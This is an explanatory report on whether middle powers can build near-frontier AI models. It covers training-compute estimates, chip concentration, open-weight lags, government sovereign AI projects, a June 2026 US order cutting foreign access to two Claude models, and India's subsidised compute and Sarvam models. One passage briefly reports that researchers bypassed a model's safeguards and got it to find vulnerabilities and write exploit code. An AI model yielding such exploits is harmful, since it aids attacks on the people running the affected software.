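# Can middle powers build AI models near the frontier, and what would it change for international coordination?

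## What it takes to build a model near the frontier

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in almost any subject. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects in other countries from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These projects are known as sovereign AI, meaning a government's effort to control some part of the AI its country relies on, such as chips, data centres, models or data. How far India, Brazil or Indonesia can get with their own models depends first on what it takes to build a good one, and estimates of that changed a lot during 2026.

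In this report, a middle power is a country with economic or regional weight that hosts no developer of the most capable models. This includes every country of such weight outside the United States and China, such as France, Japan and Indonesia. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make the same distinction in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on export controls and cyber security, where they call countries that host these developers producer states and the others dependent states.

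A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A frontier-adjacent model is a general-purpose model no more than about a year behind the best public one. A model's lag is how long after the best model it reaches the same level of capability. The one-year limit is a working choice, not a legal or technical standard, and a limit of six months or two years would classify countries differently.

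### How developers make a model

A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, which predicts each next token, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right prediction more likely. The remaining prediction error is called the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. Models gain much of their skill at science problems and code in this stage, and learn how to behave as assistants.

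A country can also build on someone else's model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on new data, such as Indonesian court rulings, at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is also cheap but requires access to the stronger model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

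Engineers measure training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives it closely enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses the same multiplier of six in its estimates. The count includes only active parameters because many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network.

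In December 2025, a Korean consortium led by SK Telecom released A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported hardware is consistent with this estimate. CNAS lists between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips running for about 73 days, so each chip would have had to sustain 200 to 300 trillion operations a second, a believable fraction of what an H200 can do. The run comes to between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million to $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

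That covers only the pretraining run. Reinforcement learning, failed runs, small-scale experiments, salaries and inference all add to it. Inference takes two operations per active parameter per token and training takes six, so a model has used as much compute for inference as for pretraining once it has processed three times its training tokens. A popular model reaches that point quickly. Running a single copy of a model is much easier. At one byte per parameter, all of A.X K1 would fit in the memory of four H200s.

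### Chips, power, money, data and people

Chips are the scarcest input for most countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that the United States has taken in 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's cumulative AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a government that buys the same amount of computing power every year sees its share of new capacity fall by 60% a year.

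The industry now sizes its largest data centres by their electricity supply, so their cost can be estimated from their power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, networking and the rest of the server, a gigawatt can run about 500,000 chips. At the same cost per chip, a training cluster of 100,000 would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. These figures are rough and more than a year old, but no plausible correction would bring the cost within the science budget of a middle-income country.

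The leading AI companies pay for such sites partly out of sales. Epoch AI estimates that even China's top six AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A national programme in Brazil or Indonesia has no comparable income to reinvest, so each new model needs new public funding.

Developers also train models on more data than they used to. In open-weight language models, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has risen about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Recent models use twenty times more data per parameter than the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommend for getting the most out of a training budget. Developers accept the extra training because smaller models are cheaper to run. Trillions of tokens do not exist in languages that make up only a small share of the web. The Korean team mixed web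 text, code and books with text extracted from Korean PDFs and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models.

Researchers are the hardest input to price, and they may matter more than older, compute-centred accounts suggested. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Much of that knowledge is held by people at a few companies, who can move elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent states can neither train frontier models at the leaders' pace nor control where skilled people work.

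### Rising budgets, falling requirements

Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on 2024 work by Cottier and colleagues, estimate that the cost of frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. But the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold each year. If that estimate is right, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two, which is close to the size of the Korean run. The leaders benefit from the same gains, so the cost of staying a fixed distance behind them has to be calculated separately.

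Followers may be reducing training compute faster than the sixfold trend. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later. The two models' capability scores are within two points of each other. That is an elevenfold reduction in compute, while the sixfold trend would predict a little more than twofold over the same period. Distillation could explain part of the difference, and so could an inaccurate estimate, since Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 number speculative.

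Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026 makes the second explanation more plausible, at least for American models in general. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the reinforcement learning stage and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

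Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 (again speculative), or about fourfold a year. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gives more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier run, some thirty times Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26. Forecasts based on the trend were therefore too pessimistic about the cost of the final training run. A chip of Nvidia's H100 class, introduced in 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours. That is 29,000 chips for 100 days, or around $200 million at $3 per chip-hour. This is a large sum, but several middle powers have announced programmes bigger than that.

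They were less wrong about everything else. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The $200 million also covers only the training run, after a laboratory has worked out how to train the model. Working that out takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A newcomer that could afford only one run, with no room for mistakes, would probably get a worse model from the same 10^26 operations.

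### How far open-weight models trail

The best evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

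For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The number of days between the two dates is that day's lag, and the headline figure is the average of these daily lags. To test for significance, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index for each sample. It treats the earlier model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

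This favors the follower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress. Six months is the better figure for a government that wants to know how old its tools would be, but even that may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work.

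Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and looked up when a public closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 on the day its weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures from release day show it at its smallest.

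Open-weight models are further behind in cyber security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on a version of the ECI built from security tests. The top open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), using its own method, estimated a similar lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. Averages like these can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Moonshot's Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of 41 software vulnerabilities, while the most capable closed models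 averaged 20.

None of these lags is for a model built by a middle power. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese, and the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The four or six months is the time it takes for a capability to reach people who can download a Chinese model. Brazil can use models with that lag as soon as it buys the hardware to run them, even if it has never built a model itself.

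A downloaded model does not stay near the frontier, however. In April 2026, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025. By December 2026, Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than a year behind, and a ministry still running it no longer had a model near the frontier. The frontier had moved from about 153 points to 174, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That rise of about 21 points was well above the 14-point trend.

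At least one middle power's own model has met the one-year test. Epoch AI gave Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, 134 points on the October 2025 edition of the index. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached that level in September 2024, about eight months before Mistral's release. But Mistral is a private company with commercial customers, and most government-backed models are less capable. All of the sovereign models that countries have trained from scratch are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

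### What governments have backed so far

CNAS compiles the fullest count of these efforts, the Sovereign AI Index. It includes a project if a government backs it, explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data. It therefore excludes models that private firms train entirely with their own money. The latest version, with data to June 2026, lists 184 projects in 67 countries, including 41 projects that began in the first half of 2026. Of the 184 projects, 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres and chip clusters, 32% involve models and 9% involve data.

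Projects are spread thinly across many countries. CNAS finds that 40% of the countries back only one project each, and India has the most, with 11. Investment is far more concentrated. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed investment rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, about the cost of the 10^26 run above, with nothing left for the experiments before it.

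Even these totals are only a rough guide, since CNAS warns that they mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. For example, the entry for Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud lists a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is nearly $900,000 a chip, many times the price of one, so most of the budget must be going to something else.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and about half disclose an American one. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but some of these may have partners they haven't disclosed. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

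Many government projects also depend on foreign models. Governments back 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, but most of the other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 whose base model has been disclosed, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Few projects used Chinese models before 2025, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries were built on them: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

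## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Claude models

Most people outside the United States who use a leading American model send requests to a data centre that the developer controls, rather than running their own copy. The developer or the US government can therefore cut off their access at any time. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models.

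### Three weeks in June

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly. By early June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The post did not name the countries, but Free Press Journal listed India, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. It also cited a report that SK Telecom, which leads the Korean consortium behind A.X K1, was one of the new partners.

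A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards that passed most cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.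 Its older models stayed available, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. How serious this was is still disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check.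 If the result is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability they could also get from a Chinese company.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as a sign that officials were still wary of releasing the technology broadly, even with safeguards. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

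OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, although the US government had published no order requiring it. OpenAI said on 26 June that, at the administration's request, the model would go first to selected partners whom the government had approved, with wider release in the following weeks. For foreign customers, the effect would have been much like that of a licence requirement.

Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer than the public to regain access. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over the rest. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported on 6 July that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had lifted them, but an Indian bank couldn't use the model either way.

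### A licence for a running service

An export control normally begins with a published rule that lists the goods, software or technology that need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

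Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using either to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country.

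The harder legal problem is what Anthropic exports when Claude answers a question from someone in Jakarta. A model's weights (its trained parameters) are the easy case because whoever receives them can run the model, but a user of a hosted model never receives them. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

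Commerce could reply that selling access might amount to handing over the technology, because rivals could distil a model of their own from enough purchased answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out this argument and gives a reason to doubt it. Engineers can also slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the machine-readable version that customers receive, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which particular outputs such as attack code are themselves controlled technology. That would support controlling those outputs, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

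A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, but the department can still restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July, the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce could therefore issue a second order as quickly as the first.

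### The three tiers of 2025

An earlier policy would have made access much more predictable, though less equal. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025) lists 18 close allies and partners, including France, Japan and South Korea, that were exempt from most controls. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. The middle group included all other countries, such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

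A middle-tier country could import 50,000 advanced chips, or far more through companies that met American security standards, each of which could buy up to 320,000 over two years. The drafters chose the limits so that these countries could train models about twelve months behind the leaders, which is the furthest behind a model can be and still count as frontier-adjacent in this report. The limits may have been looser than the drafters intended, because a single cluster of 50,000 H100-class chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, enough for most of the Claude models released in 2026, in about 58 days.

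The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models, and the threshold for closed models was to rise as open ones improved. The Claude models would have fallen below the threshold. Even if they had exceeded it, the rule would have governed copies of their weights but not conversations with them.

BIS announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Thirteen months later, Lutnick's letter put all foreign countries, including France and Japan, in the same tier.

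### What governments did next

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States to share the models and promised more money for French AI in case it didn't. He also explored a system of trusted partners through which allies could use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, had already warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal practice.

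Europe's immediate substitute was another American model. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU wanted to step up its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

India asked for access while preparing to do without it. S. Krishnan, the senior official at its IT ministry, said the ministry was already testing critical code with other models that were "60-70% as capable as Mythos". He did not explain how the ministry had measured that. The ministry also sped up work on Indian models. Proposals for a national fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, circulated within days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Outlook Business reported that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons,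 thought India should concentrate on applications rather than on building models. A lawyer whom Gupta interviewed wanted Washington to give India "allied-tier treatment", or at least clear rules for trusted partners. The diffusion rule had been clear, but it had put India in the second tier.

### Does an importer need its own model?

Many people concluded from the cut-off that a country which imports AI needs to build its own. The best precedent for this view is satellite navigation. The US military controls GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments did not want to depend on a system that a foreign military could restrict in a crisis, so in 2002 they approved their own, Galileo, which the US cannot switch off. Galileo has been slow and expensive to build, and its first services began in December 2016.

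This strategy suits models less well than satellites. A navigation satellite lasts ten years or more and remains just as useful for finding a position after a newer system appears, so Europe could take fourteen years over Galileo. Models go out of date so quickly that a government would have to pay for the equivalent of a new Galileo every year or so. GPS is also free, so the United States loses no sales by restricting it.

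American AI companies, by contrast, would lose a great deal. Gupta cites industry estimates that India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter arrived. Macron warned that American developers would lose value if their government could switch off access. Rozenshtein thought Washington had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. The risk of these losses protects foreign access to widely sold products such as Fable 5, but it does much less for Mythos 5, which only about 200 firms were due to receive and which matters more to people defending a power grid.

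Fable 5 was also off for only 18 days, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available, so most users just had to use the next best model in the meantime. That is a weak reason to start a programme that takes years. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the cut-off would last, and the letter said "until further notice". A hospital or tax office that had built its systems around Fable 5 would have needed a replacement that weekend.

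Open-weight models can provide that replacement, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Days after the cut-off, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released the open-weight GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Indian companies began to evaluate the model. The hardware for a standby copy is affordable. At one byte per parameter, even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, fits in the memory of about 20 H200 chips. These would cost $800,000, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, although serving a whole civil service would take many such sets. The loss of quality would be modest for routine work, but it could be very large for the hardest security work, as Kimi K3's failures in the British and American test suggest, and Krishnan's 60–70% is no reassurance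 on that point.

The fallback depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights, and they could stop. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports from July that China was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. Importers would keep the models they had downloaded, but these would soon be out of date, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier in December. Chinese releases have continued so far, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, nearly four months after those reports. Washington could also make Chinese models harder to use. On the day BIS dropped the diffusion rule, it announced guidance warning of the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models.

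If both countries closed their best models, a middle power with its own trained staff could at least keep improving the last open ones. This is a better argument for a domestic programme than the 18-day cut-off in June, because no government-backed model comes close to Mythos 5 or could have replaced it. A domestic model would also not free a country from American export controls. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that buyers there would divert them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian laboratory therefore has to apply for a licence to get chips for training a Brazilian model, even though a qualifying American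 cloud provider can equip a data centre in São Paulo with the same chips without one.

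## India trains its own models on subsidised chips

India had been paying for its own models for two years before the June cut-off. In March 2024, its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1 billion) over five years. More than 40% of that is for computing subsidies, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The rest is for six other areas, including model development and training people.

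### A shared pool of chips

The government subsidises time on privately supplied GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) rather than buying chips itself. Companies bid to supply the GPUs, and the lowest bid for each type sets its hourly price. Startups, researchers and public bodies apply for time, and the government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved applicants. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the lowest bid for an Nvidia H100 at around ₹140 an hour. With the full subsidy, a startup pays about ₹84, or 84 cents, well under the $3 commercial price assumed above.

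By August 2026, the pool held more than 38,000 GPUs. In the first round of bidding, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the newer H200s. Four more companies joined in the second round. The pool is still smaller than the 50,000 chips that the diffusion rule would have allowed India.

Officials nevertheless complain that too few people use it, as one told Business Standard in October. The government will probably encourage suppliers to sell time abroad at commercial rates. The suppliers had asked for this, so they had an interest in describing Indian demand as weak. The ministry has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of time from the suppliers and allocate it as applications arrive. At ₹115 per GPU-hour, the average lowest bid in the first three rounds, that would cost ₹50 billion, probably more than the mission's entire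 allocation for computing. User fees would recover part of this only if enough people use the GPUs.

India could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The run would take 69 million H100-hours, which would cost ₹9.7 billion at the mission's prices, less than a tenth of the mission's budget. But the chips in a training run have to constantly exchange results over very fast links, and the mission's chips are spread across the data centres of 14 suppliers.

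### Which developers get the chips

Committees choose which model builders to support. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that by July 2026 they had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

These developers receive most of the subsidy. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Sixteen of these were for model builders, and they accounted for ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion committed, or 83%. Government departments and state companies accounted for 12.5%, and researchers and students for 0.8%. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that building models is a legitimate priority, but they think the committees have too much control over a scarce resource and want support to reach many more kinds of company.

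India's funding for model builders seems to be spread too thinly to keep up with the frontier. If all ₹10.58 billion went on the 40% discount for H100s, it would subsidise about 190 million chip-hours, or roughly 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the mission has divided the money among 16 approvals.

The state gets a small shareholding in return for subsidised computing. Sarvam, the best-known of the developers, gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that officials expected the government to end up with 1–2% of the company. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that is worth $15 million to $30 million. A 40% discount on 4,096 H100s for a year would come to about $20 million, so the government is getting roughly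 fair value. But a stake of that size gives it almost no say in what Sarvam does.

### How Sarvam built its 105B model

Sarvam, founded in Bengaluru in 2023 by Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, was the first startup the mission selected. In early 2026, it released two open-weight models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes both as trained from scratch in India on the mission's chips.

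Sarvam 105B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. This lets it store information in 105 billion parameters while using only a fraction of them for each token. It also keeps a compressed record of the text it has processed, which saves memory on long documents.

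Sarvam AI's model card gives 10.3 billion active parameters, and the published dimensions fit that number. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, it has about 25 million parameters, and a 105-billion-parameter model has room for about 32 layers of 128 experts. Nine experts in each of 32 layers make 7.2 billion active parameters. The remaining three billion or so would be the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers and the vocabulary. Sarvam trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, so:

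6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 135 times less than 10^26, and a little over a third of the estimate for Korea's A.X K1.

NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100s. If each chip ran at about 40% of its theoretical maximum speed, as assumed earlier, 4,096 of them would finish the pretraining run in a little over five days. The run would use about 515,000 chip-hours, which cost only ₹72 million (around $700,000) at the mission's price. The same chips would need almost two years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

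The five-day estimate covers only part of the computing needed to develop a model. It leaves out failed runs, and NVIDIA writes that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long pretraining runs, although NVIDIA has an interest in stressing how hard the job was before it helped. It also leaves out the trial runs Sarvam used to choose its mix of data, the generation of synthetic text, and the training of Sarvam 30B on 16 trillion tokens. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning as well, which Kaplan's figure for Claude includes, so the true gap is somewhat smaller than 135-fold.

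Sarvam trained its models' parameters from scratch, but the chips, the networking and much of the training software came from Nvidia, which also lists its Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. The foreign chips that the mission's suppliers offer also come from American companies, so the programme depends on US export policy. India's membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, may make that dependence less risky.

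### Where it wins and loses

Sarvam compared its model with three open-weight models of similar size released in the second half of 2025: GLM-4.5-Air from Z.ai, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

| Test (% score) | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
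| Beyond AIME (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short coding problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |

These are good results for a company's first model of this size. The weak point is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can find and fix real faults in large open-source programs. Sarvam 105B fixed 45% of them, well behind GLM-4.5-Air. It did much better on short coding problems, so it can write new code but has more trouble working through existing code. This weakness matters because software engineering is one of the main things businesses buy the leading models for.

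Sarvam AI also published a comparison with larger models from spring 2025, which gives a rough idea of the lag. OpenAI's small o4-mini, released in April 2025, beat Sarvam 105B on six of the nine tests. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini scored 68.1, and all four of the larger models beat Sarvam 105B. Sarvam 105B was therefore about ten months behind a small OpenAI model when it came out, and further behind on software engineering. By December 2026, models of that standard were around 20 months old, so even if Sarvam 105B counted as frontier-adjacent at release, it no longer does.

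Sarvam claims a clear lead in Indian languages. It wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into India's 22 official languages, and presented each one in both the native script and the Latin letters people often use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 judged pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding.

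Sarvam designed this test, and a model can score points for fluency and script without answering more accurately. Prompts translated from English may also differ from what people in Odisha or Manipur would ask. Sarvam has published the prompts, so others can repeat the test. A lead of this size probably reflects a real advantage over the models in the comparison, but it is weaker evidence of an advantage over the best closed models, which have also improved in Indian languages.

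### The trillion-parameter model

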